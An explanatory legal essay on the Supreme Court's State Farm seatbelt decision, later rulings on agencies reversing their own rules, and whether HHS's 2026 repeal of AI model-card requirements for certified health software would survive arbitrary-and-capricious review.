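# State Farm and the rescission of AI safety rules: what US courts require of agencies, and why executive orders fall outside

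## What did the Supreme Court decide in State Farm?

On June 24, 1983, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.*, the US Supreme Court held that the federal government had not given adequate reasons for withdrawing, in 1981, a car safety rule it had adopted in 1977. The Court also held that an agency withdrawing a safety rule must meet the same test as an agency making one. Lawyers still start from that test when a new administration removes its predecessor's rules, including, in 2026, a rule on AI in health software.

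### Rules, courts and executive orders

Congress often writes statutes in general terms and leaves agencies to settle the details by issuing rules. A rule, also called a regulation, binds people much as a statute does. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) gives technical expertise as perhaps the main reason for this arrangement. It also notes the common complaint that the officials who write rules answer less directly to voters than members of Congress do. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute, keeps some check on those officials by governing how agencies make rules and how courts review them.

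Agencies usually make rules through notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and typically gives the public at least 30 days to respond. It reads the comments and may revise the proposal, then publishes a final rule with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose and its answers to the important comments. There are exceptions for guidance documents and for cases where the agency has good cause to skip the procedure, but not for repeals. The *Administrative Procedure Act* defines rule making as "formulating, amending, or repealing a rule", so a rescission (the withdrawal of an existing rule) ordinarily goes through the same steps.

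Someone harmed by a rule or its repeal can generally sue once there is final agency action, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences. The court may cancel the decision if the agency exceeded the power Congress gave it, violated the Constitution, skipped a required procedure, or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way. The Supreme Court decided State Farm on the last of these grounds, which concerns the quality of the agency's reasoning.

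Executive orders differ from agency rules. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, describes executive orders as written instruments through which a President issues directives to shape policy. The President can sign one without a public comment period, and a successor can generally undo it the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example. George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors in 1992 to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in 2009.

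### The long history of Standard 208

In 1966 Congress directed the Secretary of Transportation to issue safety standards for motor vehicles. Standard 208, issued in 1967, required seatbelts in all cars. Too few people wore them, so the department turned to "passive restraints", devices that protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. The two main kinds were airbags and automatic belts, which move into place around the occupant when the car door closes.

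In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), Justice White wrote for the Court that the government had issued roughly 60 rulemaking notices over the years, imposing, amending, rescinding and reimposing the passive restraint requirement before rescinding it again. One early version let carmakers install an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until the occupants buckled up. The public hated the interlock, and Congress banned rules requiring it in 1974. Two years later, Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspended the passive restraint requirement because he feared similar resistance, although he thought the technology feasible and affordable. His successor, Brock Adams, reinstated it within months of taking office.

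Adams's 1977 version, Modified Standard 208, was to apply to large cars from the 1982 model year and to all cars by 1984. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which handles these standards for the department, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

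The agency had assumed that carmakers would put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40%. By 1981 they were planning automatic belts for about 99%, and most of those belts would be detachable, so an owner could unbuckle the belt once and leave it that way. The automatic belt that the agency approved in 1971 could not be detached, but in 1974 it accepted a manufacturer's suggestion of an ordinary latch, on condition that an interlock and a buzzer discourage people from leaving the belt undone. When Congress outlawed those devices later that year, the agency dropped the condition but continued to allow the latch.

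Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, and in February the new Secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the rulemaking, citing the car industry's economic difficulties. NHTSA rescinded the requirement that October. It did not dispute that the technology worked, but argued that a detached automatic belt is no better than a manual one, so it could no longer predict a significant increase in belt use. It considered it unreasonable to spend about $1 billion on such a doubtful benefit. It also feared that the public would see the requirement as expensive and useless and turn against later safety efforts.

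State Farm, a large car insurer, and an insurers' trade association challenged the rescission and won in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (1982). The court found it hard to say how closely judges should review a rescission. A rescission resembles a refusal to regulate, which courts very rarely overturn. But Judge Abner Mikva also saw "danger signals" in abrupt reversals, because they may mean that an agency is ignoring what Congress wanted. He read several episodes in Congress between 1974 and 1980 as close to an endorsement of passive restraints, so he asked the agency for "increasingly clear and convincing reasons".

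### Why a repeal gets the same review as a new rule

The carmakers argued before the Supreme Court that courts should hardly review an agency's decision to rescind a rule, because courts hardly review a decision not to regulate in the first place.

White rejected the carmakers' argument that revoking a rule should be reviewed like declining to issue one. The 1966 act provided for judicial review of orders "establishing, amending, or revoking" a safety standard, and the carmakers' reading would have made "revoking" meaningless. White also reasoned that an agency repealing a rule, unlike one that has never acted, has already concluded that the rule carries out Congress's policy. It must therefore explain why it now thinks otherwise, and White required a reasoned analysis "beyond that which may be required when an agency does not act".

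The Court required more justification for a repeal than for inaction, but no more than for a new rule. White conceded that deregulation may be easier to justify in practice, since removing a rule may spare people the costs of complying with it. But "the direction in which an agency chooses to move" does not change the standard of review. White also pointed out that changing circumstances can call for a revised or stricter rule as readily as for repeal.

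The Court rejected the D.C. Circuit's more demanding test for the same reason. Votes and failed bills in later Congresses do not change the standard of review, and in this case they were mixed. In 1979, for example, the House voted overwhelmingly to deny NHTSA money to administer a restraint standard unless buyers could choose manual belts. State Farm itself agreed that this history did not call for stricter review.

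The holding has not been confined to cars, although part of White's argument rests on the wording of a car safety statute. White also wrote that nothing in the APA supports treating a revocation like a refusal to act. Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, report that courts generally give the rescission of a rule the same scrutiny as its issuance.

### Four ways to be arbitrary

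Arbitrary-and-capricious review is narrow, and a court may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's. But the agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The government had argued for a weaker test, the minimal rationality that courts require of an act of Congress under the Due Process Clause. In a footnote, Justice White declined to give agencies the same benefit of the doubt as Congress.

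The opinion then lists four ways in which a rule would normally fail. The examples here are invented.

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. Congress tells an agency to set a limit for lead in water on health grounds alone, and the agency loosens the limit to protect jobs at a pipe factory.
- It "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". An agency lengthens the hours that truck drivers may work and never discusses fatigue.
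- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it. An agency calls a crib design safe when the tests in its own file show the side rail collapsing.
- Its explanation is so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor expertise could account for it. An agency predicts that firing half its inspectors will double the number of inspections, with no change in how they work.

A court judges the agency on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. Judges can uphold a decision "of less than ideal clarity" if they can follow the agency's reasoning, but neither they nor the agency's lawyers can later supply a missing reason.

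### The option nobody discussed

All nine justices agreed on the first failure, that NHTSA had not considered an airbags-only rule. Modified Standard 208 allowed either automatic seatbelts or airbags. NHTSA had concluded that detachable automatic belts would not deliver the expected benefit, but its own 1981 analysis repeated that airbag technology was sound and effective. Taken at face value, those findings supported removing detachable belts from the list of acceptable devices, or requiring airbags. The agency instead dropped the whole requirement, and Justice White found "not one sentence" on an airbags-only rule in its explanation.

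The industry's lawyers gave the Court several reasons why such a rule would have been a bad idea, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the likely public reaction. These may have been good reasons, but the Court could not uphold the agency's decision on them because the agency had not given them itself.

Because an agency can always be accused of overlooking some alternative, White kept the duty to consider alternatives narrow. The Court had held in 1978, in *Vermont Yankee*, that a rulemaking does not fail merely because the agency did not consider every conceivable option. But airbags were a "technological alternative within the ambit of the existing Standard". The rule already named them, and the agency had already found them effective and worth their cost. An agency repealing a rule must therefore consider an obvious narrower fix within the rule, but not everything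 else it might have done. The Court also said the agency did not have to keep enforcing a requirement it thought ineffective while it studied the question, because it could have suspended the requirement or delayed its start.

### Automatic belts and "substantial uncertainty"

The second failure concerned the belts, and the Court split 5 to 4 on it. NHTSA said it could not reliably predict even a 5 percentage point rise in belt use. The D.C. Circuit explained that, by NHTSA's own figures, belt use had to rise 13 points, from 11% to 24%, to justify the standard's cost.

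Surveys had found much larger effects. In Volkswagen Rabbits, belt use was 34% with manual belts and 84% with automatic ones. In 1978 and 1979 Chevrolet Chevettes, it was 34% and 72%. The agency discounted these surveys because the belts had devices to discourage detachment and because the people who bought such cars were not typical drivers. Use also rose from 31% to 70% in the 1980 Chevettes, which General Motors sold without the ignition interlock. Even so, White left it to the agency to weigh the surveys, because this was exactly the kind of question on which judges should hesitate to intrude.

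That left a record with no reliable forecast either way, and the carmakers argued that "substantial uncertainty" about a rule's benefits is reason enough to repeal it. The Court agreed with much of this. An agency may revoke a standard because of serious uncertainty, even without direct evidence that the standard will fail, since regulators often have to act on incomplete data. But the record has to support the uncertainty, and the agency has to explain it rather than merely assert it. Ordinarily the agency should also say why it is repealing the rule now instead of looking for more evidence first.

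NHTSA's explanation failed because it treated a detached automatic belt as equivalent to a manual belt. A manual belt requires a new decision on every trip, while an automatic belt, once reconnected, keeps working until someone disconnects it, so inertia favors its use. The agency's own surveys suggested that most people who did not buckle up were forgetful or found belts a bother, and that 20% to 50% of motorists wore belts at least sometimes. Automatic belts might turn those occasional users into regular ones. White left the question of whether they would to the agency, which had not yet addressed it. The agency also had to reconsider its judgment about cost, because the $1 billion looked unreasonable only on the assumption that the benefits were minimal.

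The Court also found that NHTSA had dismissed nondetachable belts too quickly. One design let the belt "spool out" so that the wearer could escape after a crash. NHTSA had grouped it with the unpopular ignition interlock as a "use-compelling" feature and rejected both, citing people's fear of being trapped. Yet the agency had approved the spool-out design in 1978 as easy to escape from, and unlike the interlock, it does not prevent a car from starting. White wrote that the agency could change its mind but had to explain why.

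### Rehnquist's partial dissent

Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justices Lewis Powell and Sandra Day O'Connor, agreed that NHTSA should have explained why it abandoned airbags and spool-out belts. They disagreed with the majority only about detachable belts, where Rehnquist thought the agency's explanation was "by no means a model" but adequate. NHTSA had admitted that seat belt use would probably rise somewhat, had judged the rise too small to be worth the money, and had given a sensible reason for distrusting surveys of people who had chosen to buy cars with interlocked belts.

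The dissent has a point. The majority's argument about inertia is plausible, but it is a guess about human behavior, and courts usually leave such guesses to the agency. However, the majority sent the question back to the agency to answer, without adopting the guess itself.

Rehnquist then wrote that the reversal seemed related to the election of a President from another party, which the majority had not discussed. He called a change of administration "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise the costs and benefits of its programs, since new officials may worry more about public resistance or uncertainty than their predecessors did. But he added that the agency must stay within the bounds Congress has set, and that a new administration may not refuse to enforce laws it dislikes. White's opinion is consistent with this. It accepted that an agency's view of the public interest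 may change "either with or without a change in circumstances". All nine justices accepted that an election could justify weighing the evidence differently, but not that it excused the agency's failure to address airbags.

### What happened to the rule

The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA for further consideration, without ordering airbags or requiring the agency to keep the 1977 standard. Rehnquist noted that the agency could still repeal the entire standard if it found a rational explanation.

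The department suspended the requirement for a year and started again, with repeal still among the options. It held hearings in three cities and received more than 6,000 comments by its first deadline. The Department of Transportation's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) then restored the passive restraint requirement. Carmakers had to put automatic protection in 10% of the cars they built after September 1, 1986, then 25%, then 40%, and in all cars built after September 1, 1989. During the phase-in, a car counted as one and a half cars if it protected its driver with an airbag or another device that wasn't an automatic belt.

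Under the rule, the department would rescind the passive restraint requirement if, by April 1, 1989, states with two-thirds of the US population passed laws requiring people to wear seatbelts that met federal criteria. The department believed that such laws would save the most lives soonest, at almost no cost.

This time Secretary Elizabeth Dole explained why she was not requiring airbags alone. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, filed in the Supreme Court in March 1987, lists her reasons: an estimated $320 added to the price of a car and $800 to replace an airbag after a crash, doubts about how well airbags worked in small cars, public fear of accidental inflation, and the risk of freezing the technology. She reversed the 1981 finding on detachable belts, citing the Court's point about inertia. Her forecast of automatic belt use still ranged from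 20% to 70%. The uncertainty had hardly shrunk since 1981, but the department now explained how it had reached a decision despite it.

New York challenged the choice not to require airbags or nondetachable belts, and lost. The insurers challenged the condition about state laws, which they called a "trap door". In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Elizabeth Dole* (1986), the D.C. Circuit declined to rule on the condition yet because it would probably never be met. Twenty states with 60% of the population had passed belt laws by then, but apparently none of those laws met the federal criteria. The requirement survived, and *49 CFR Part 571*, a later NHTSA notice on airbag safety, dates mandatory automatic protection from the late 1980s. NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 1,828 people between 1986 and February 1997.

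## What must an agency show today when it reverses its own rule?

State Farm is still good law, though the Supreme Court now often shortens its test to a phrase from a 2021 case, which requires an agency's decision to be "reasonable and reasonably explained". Most of the cases since State Farm concern what counts as an adequate explanation when an agency changes its position.

### The new policy need not be better than the old

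For decades the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, generally did not punish a broadcaster for a single unscripted swear word. It dropped that policy in 2004 and later found two Fox broadcasts indecent because Cher and Nicole Richie had sworn during live awards shows. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the change 5 to 4.

Justice Antonin Scalia reaffirmed that courts should not review a change in agency policy more strictly than a first policy. As Bolinder (2026) recounts in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, the agency must show that it knows it is changing course, so it cannot silently ignore a rule that is still in effect. It must also give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not convince a court that they are better than the reasons for the old one.

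Scalia wrote that an agency must explain a reversal more fully when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict its earlier ones, or when the old policy created serious reliance interests, meaning that people made plans or investments because it was in force. He added that an agency may have to obtain readily available data, but not evidence that would require an impossible experiment, such as exposing some children to televised swearing and shielding others from all of it.

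In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Labor Department lost because it gave almost no explanation for reversing a position that car dealers had relied on. Since 1978 it had accepted that dealers did not owe overtime to service advisors, the employees who sell repairs. Dealers built their pay plans around that position, and the department reversed it in 2011.

### The stated reason must be the real one

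In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But the evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts found that the evidence could support Ross's choice but sent the decision back because the Voting Rights Act explanation was contrived. WBHM's *Trump's executive actions are getting challenged as 'arbitrary.' What does that mean?* notes that courts rarely do this. Roberts accepted that officials come into office with policy preferences and may have unstated reasons alongside their stated ones. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented on this point, hoped the ruling would prove "a ticket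 good for this day and this train only", and Bolinder thinks that so far it has. The case poses little risk to an agency that openly says it is repealing a rule because the new administration weighs the costs differently.

### Reliance and the option in between

The Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals program (DACA), which began in 2012, allowed about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children to stay and work. In 2017 Elaine Duke, the Acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended it after the Attorney General advised her that it was unlawful.

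DACA protected people from deportation and made them eligible for work permits and some benefits. The legal objection was mainly to the work permits and benefits, yet Duke never discussed keeping only the protection from deportation. In *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), Roberts treated this as the same mistake NHTSA had made with airbags, which was to ignore an obvious alternative within the existing policy. Duke had also failed to consider that recipients had relied on DACA when they enrolled in degree courses, started careers and bought homes. The department could have decided that other interests mattered more, but it had to take this reliance into account.

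Nine months after Duke's decision, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a memorandum with fuller reasons. Roberts declined to consider the reasons Duke had not given. An agency may elaborate on its original reasons, or make a new decision and give new reasons for it, but it may not defend an old decision with reasons it thought of later.

### Answering the comments

The dispute in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) was over a comment on a federal plan to control ozone pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had rejected more than 20 states' own plans and written one plan for all of them. It based the required cuts on the point at which further spending would bring diminishing returns across the group. Commenters asked whether those cuts would still be justified if some states dropped out. Courts soon put the rejections on hold for about half of the states.

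The EPA replied that the plan was severable, meaning the rest would stand if part of it fell. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for five justices, answered that "awareness is not itself an explanation". The Court suspended the plan while the lawsuit continued, so its decision was a prediction of who would win, not a final ruling.

In dissent, Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the EPA's cost thresholds did not depend on how many states took part, which would make the unanswered comment unimportant. The agency had received thousands of comments, and a challenger with enough lawyers can usually find one that the agency barely answered. The majority's standard is therefore easiest to defend when the comment attacks an assumption that the agency's whole rule depends on.

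### Has the agency changed its position at all?

*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) began when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to let two companies sell flavored e-cigarette liquids. The companies argued that the FDA had told applicants to expect one standard of evidence and then applied another.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a unanimous Court, explained that the change-in-position doctrine requires a court to decide first whether the agency changed an existing policy and, if it did, whether it showed that it knew this and offered good reasons. The companies' challenge on scientific evidence failed at the first step because the FDA's earlier guidance was vague enough to be consistent with what it later did. The FDA had also told applicants that their marketing plans were critical, but then didn't read them. The Court sent that issue back to the appeals court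 to reconsider whether the error was harmless.

The first question is rarely in doubt when an agency formally repeals a rule, so the argument moves straight to the reasons.

### What the statute means and what to do with it

An agency can defend a repeal by arguing either that Congress never authorized the old rule or that the rule was lawful but unwise. Since 2024, courts have treated these two defenses very differently.

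Under *Chevron* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If the statute leaves a choice to the agency, the court determines the limits of that choice, then applies *State Farm* to decide whether the agency reasoned properly within them.

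*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) illustrates this division between courts and agencies. A federal statute required a "detailed" report on the environmental effects of a new railroad in Utah. It was up to the Court to interpret "detailed", but largely up to the agency to choose which details to include in its report of more than 3,600 pages.

If an agency repeals a rule only because it believes the rule was unlawful, the repeal fails when a court reads the statute differently, because the court cannot uphold the repeal for policy reasons the agency never gave. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) reports early figures in which the government wins about half of its disputes over statutory meaning, down from about 70% under *Chevron*.

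### How closely should judges look?

Bolinder, a law professor who argued *Loper Bright* in the D.C. Circuit before it reached the Supreme Court, wants judges to be stricter about law and gentler about policy, and to settle the legal question first. Suppose a statute lets an agency require a "reasonable number" of cleaning devices on a smokestack, and the industry norm is 5 to 10. An agency that demands a million has broken the statute, so the judge doesn't reach the *State Farm* question. Once the judge has decided what range "reasonable" permits, the agency may choose a number within it.

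Bolinder fears that courts will blur the two steps and in effect revive *Chevron*. His example is *Relentless*, the companion case to *Loper Bright*. In July 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled against the fishing companies again, partly because the words "necessary and appropriate" gave the agency wide discretion. Bolinder thinks the judge should first have decided what those words allow.

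At the second step, Bolinder would have a court intervene only when an agency has given no real explanation or has acted on what Justice Benjamin Cardozo called a "whim" in a 1936 case. On the seatbelt question he sides with Rehnquist and sums up State Farm as "right test; wrong result". He cites a 2016 survey by Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, who found that agencies had lost only 13% of the 64 arbitrariness challenges the Supreme Court had decided since the 1982–83 term. He also cites a 2007 study by Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein, who found that judges appointed by Democrats were far more likely to uphold liberal agency decisions than conservative ones, and that Republican appointees showed the opposite pattern. If close review allows judges' politics to influence their rulings, that is a good argument for less of it.

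Justice Stephen Breyer argued in his *Fox* dissent, which three other justices joined, that an agency must give good reasons for its new policy and also explain why it changed. To do that, it must answer the considerations that led it to the old policy. Otherwise, it could reverse itself after every election without addressing its own earlier work.

Breyer lost that vote, but courts have not since settled on the position Bolinder wants either. Bolinder reads *Ohio* as a case in which the EPA gave no explanation. That reading seems too favorable to his theory, because the EPA did give an answer and five justices found it inadequate. Duke also had a reason for ending DACA, and she lost because of what she left out. Vermeule doubts that *Loper Bright* changed much in practice. Statutes often use broad words such as "appropriate," and a judge who reads them as grants of discretion will still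 defer to the agency.

### Repealing a rule without public comment

An agency must use notice and comment to repeal a rule, as it must to issue one, unless it has "good cause" to find the procedure impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

On April 9, 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum urging agencies to use this exception widely. As Callahan, Tutt and colleagues (2025) describe in *Deregulatory Executive Orders*, agencies had to check their regulations against ten Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright* and *Ohio v. EPA*. They then had to move immediately to repeal those that were clearly unlawful, without notice and comment wherever the exception allowed. Trump justified skipping notice and comment on the grounds that enforcing an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest and that comments are unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires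 the repeal.

In October 2025, according to Dobkin and colleagues, the White House office that reviews regulations promised to review repeals of "facially unlawful" rules within 14 days, down from a maximum of 120.

Callahan and colleagues, lawyers at Arnold & Porter, object that nobody has ever understood the APA to let an agency skip public comment because the President told it to. The argument that comments are unnecessary because the rule is unlawful is also usually circular, since commenters would often dispute whether the rule is unlawful. The argument is stronger where the Supreme Court has already struck down an identical rule.

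Courts have long read the exception narrowly. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit threw out a rule that the EPA had issued without public comment to help one engine maker. The court limited "unnecessary" to routine matters of little consequence to the industry or the public. That reading is hard to reconcile with using the exception for major repeals, though no court seems to have ruled yet on the memorandum's theory.

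A government can also ask a court to cancel a rule it dislikes, with mixed results. In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused the Trump administration's request to cancel a Biden-era limit on soot, as Law360 reported in *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*. But in October Justice Alito left in place a settlement, approved by a Texas judge, that canceled a rule letting immigration courts temporarily close cases, according to Law360's *High Court Refuses To Undo Texas Immigration Rule Deal*.

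### What a court can do about an unlawful repeal

A court that finds a repeal arbitrary will usually remand it, which means sending it back to the agency, as the Supreme Court did in State Farm. The court can also order vacatur, which cancels the repeal and normally brings the old rule back for everyone. Sometimes a court remands without vacatur, leaving the repeal in force while the agency corrects its explanation. The D.C. Circuit decides whether to vacate by weighing how serious the error was and how much disruption vacatur would cause.

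Vacatur is common. In June 2026 a judge vacated most of a 2025 health department rule on enrollment in Affordable Care Act insurance (Parduhn, 2026, *Judge vacates most of controversial 2025 ACA enrollment, eligibility rule*). The department appealed in July.

The government now disputes whether the APA allows this remedy. The statute tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, which Nachmany (2025), in *Vacatur as Complete Relief*, explains could mean canceling the rule entirely or only disregarding it in the case before the court. He warns that the second reading could leave people whom a rule does not regulate without a remedy. This problem is especially serious when an agency repeals a safety rule. A company can wait for the government to enforce a rule and then ask the judge to disregard it, but people who lose a rule's protection have no similar opportunity, because nobody enforces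 a repeal against them.

The dispute over vacatur crosses party lines. The Biden administration argued against vacatur in *United States v. Texas* (2023), and Roberts called its position "fairly radical", according to JD Supra's *Universal Vacatur in Transition*. Gorsuch was more sympathetic to the administration's position, and the Court left the question open. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Court restricted universal injunctions, which are orders that stop the government from applying a policy to anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* suggests that this decision may strengthen doubts about vacatur. In September 2026, Judge Kathryn Mizelle in Florida went further and wrote that even an explicit act of Congress probably could not give courts the power of vacatur, according to Blackman's *District Court Declares Vacatur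 (Likely) Unconstitutional* (2026).

A case about surprise medical bills may settle the matter. *En Banc 5th Circuit Nixes Part Of Agencies' No Surprises Act Rule* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the full Fifth Circuit upheld the universal vacatur of two provisions of a federal billing rule and reversed the vacatur of a third. On October 14 the government asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the APA authorizes universal vacatur and, if so, when. *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (Supreme Court Report, 2026) listed the petition as pending in mid-October, with a response due on November 13, and estimated a 76% chance that the Court would take the case. A ruling for the government could leave people who successfully challenge a repeal unable to restore the old rule for everyone.

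## Would the removal of the AI model card rule for health software pass?

Hospitals use software to predict which patients are developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or will soon be readmitted. In January 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule, HTI-1, that required many developers of these tools to disclose how they had built and tested them. In October 2026 a second rule, HTI-5, removed the requirement. HHS took public comments, announced that it was changing course and gave reasons, so a legal challenge would mostly concern whether those reasons were good enough.

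### What HTI-1 required

Both rules came from HHS's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a certification program for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programs. A law firm's summary, Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

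The AI model card requirement applied from January 2025 to certified software that offered a predictive tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the 31 "source attributes" that developers had to show users. They included who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its performance, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. They had to disclose this risk management publicly, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association.

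A hospital choosing a sepsis alert could check the card to see whether the developer had tested the alert on patients like its own. The California Department of Justice (2026), in a comment letter opposing the repeal, gives examples of what can go wrong without such checks. It cites a 2019 study in *Science* of an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. The algorithm used past spending to measure medical need. Less was spent on Black patients because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how sick they were. The letter also cites a 2022 news report that Epic, a large vendor of health records software, had overhauled its sepsis algorithm after criticism of the algorithm's faulty alarms.

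ONC (2024) presented HTI-1 as a way to improve "algorithm transparency", and it expected the disclosures to save money as well as improve care.

### From the proposal to the final rule

ASTP/ONC, as ONC was then called, published the proposed repeal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), on December 29, 2025. The public had until February 27, 2026, to comment. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revised seven others.

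The final rule removed 14 criteria and revised seven. Gayed (2026) reports in an investor newsletter article, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, that ONC had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria but kept them after most commenters objected. A large majority of commenters also opposed removing the model cards, according to Nonalgorithmic, but ONC removed them and the risk management requirement.

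*Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by its auditors at GAO, confirms that HTI-5 takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for a few amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027. Nonalgorithmic gives the December date for the AI provisions.

HHS says the rule will save $1.55 billion. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely from 2027, discounted at 7%. The figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost.

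The estimate also doesn't seem to depend much on how many criteria ONC removed. eCQI Resource Center's *HHS Releases the HTI-5 Proposed Rule* put the estimate at $1.53 billion for the proposal, which would have removed more than twice as many. Perhaps ONC changed its method, or perhaps the criteria it kept cost developers little. A court weighing the cost of the AI requirements against their benefits would need a separate figure for those requirements.

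### ONC's reasons

The California Department of Justice quotes ONC's reasons from the proposal. ONC thought most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use source attributes. It had found "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed one. It had also found no published research showing that the disclosures helped health care organizations evaluate and use AI.

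ONC also reported that certified developers found it "unacceptable" to face requirements that other companies selling similar tools did not. It expected removing the burden to promote innovation. Finally, it cited Executive Order 14179, President Trump's 2025 order on AI, though a presidential order does not excuse an agency from judicial review. California's letter cites recent APA cases on this point. It does not cite State Farm, although several of its arguments closely resemble the ones that succeeded there.

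By October 2026 ONC had added another reason. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Gayed reports that ONC had seen no benefits that justified the cost and noted that the requirements affected a relatively small group of developers.

Two of State Farm's four grounds would probably not help a challenger. ONC does not seem to have relied on factors that Congress ruled out, since its statutory goals include lower costs and competition as well as better care. Its explanation is also plausible, because a doctor on a busy ward may well ignore a screen about training data. A challenger would do better to argue that the evidence contradicts ONC's reasons, or that ONC overlooked something important.

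### "No publicly available evidence"

The requirement had applied for less than a year when ONC proposed the repeal. Hospitals take time to choose software, and researchers then take time to study the results, so the lack of published research was weak evidence about whether the cards worked.

Like NHTSA in 1981, ONC was arguing from uncertainty, and under State Farm it would ordinarily have to explain why it did not look for more evidence first. ONC could have examined feedback on the tools, which HIMSS notes certified software had to let users export, including the date, the location and the action the user took. That feedback would not show who had read a model card, but ONC could have asked hospitals that directly.

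ONC has a better case than NHTSA in one respect. The 1977 car standard never took effect, so NHTSA could only predict how drivers would behave. ONC's requirement had applied for almost 22 months when ONC issued the final rule, the decision a court would review. If few commenters could describe a hospital using the cards, ONC could reasonably count that against the requirement.

California offers better evidence that hospitals want this information than that they use the cards. In August 2022, the state's Department of Justice began asking hospitals about their algorithms. Many said they relied on vendors' own assessments that the tools were ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had modeled the data, because vendors treated important information as proprietary. These findings show why a hospital might want a model card, but the inquiry began more than two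 years before developers had to provide one.

The letter also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. About 90% of the more than 150 responses rated AI transparency as important, but giving that answer required no commitment. The letter adds that the coalition introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, later that year. This is better evidence of demand, but it also helps ONC argue that hospitals can get the information without a federal requirement.

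A court would therefore probably accept ONC's finding that few clinicians use the cards. The harder question is whether that finding justifies abolishing them.

### The people who choose the software

According to Nonalgorithmic, some commenters told ONC that the main readers of model cards were never clinicians, but the hospital staff who buy software, oversee its use and check its safety. The old regulation supports this view, since ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) required software to let "a limited set of identified users" select which predictive tools to activate. A committee that reads a card once, before the hospital turns on a sepsis alert, can protect many patients whose doctors never see the card.

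If the problem was that clinicians ignored the cards during care, ONC could have stopped requiring developers to show them to clinicians but still required them to give the cards to hospitals. It could also have shortened the list of 31 attributes. The California Department of Justice argued that if providers had trouble using the cards, ONC should consider revising them.

A card for purchasers would have kept part of the existing rule and avoided the problem ONC described. It resembles the airbags-only rule that NHTSA never discussed in State Farm, so it is the kind of alternative an agency should discuss.

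The same reasoning is an even weaker justification for dropping the risk management requirement. A developer can notice and fix a sepsis alert that is becoming less accurate, whether or not anyone reads a model card. ONC therefore needs other reasons for that part of the repeal, such as the requirement's cost or the existence of other regulators.

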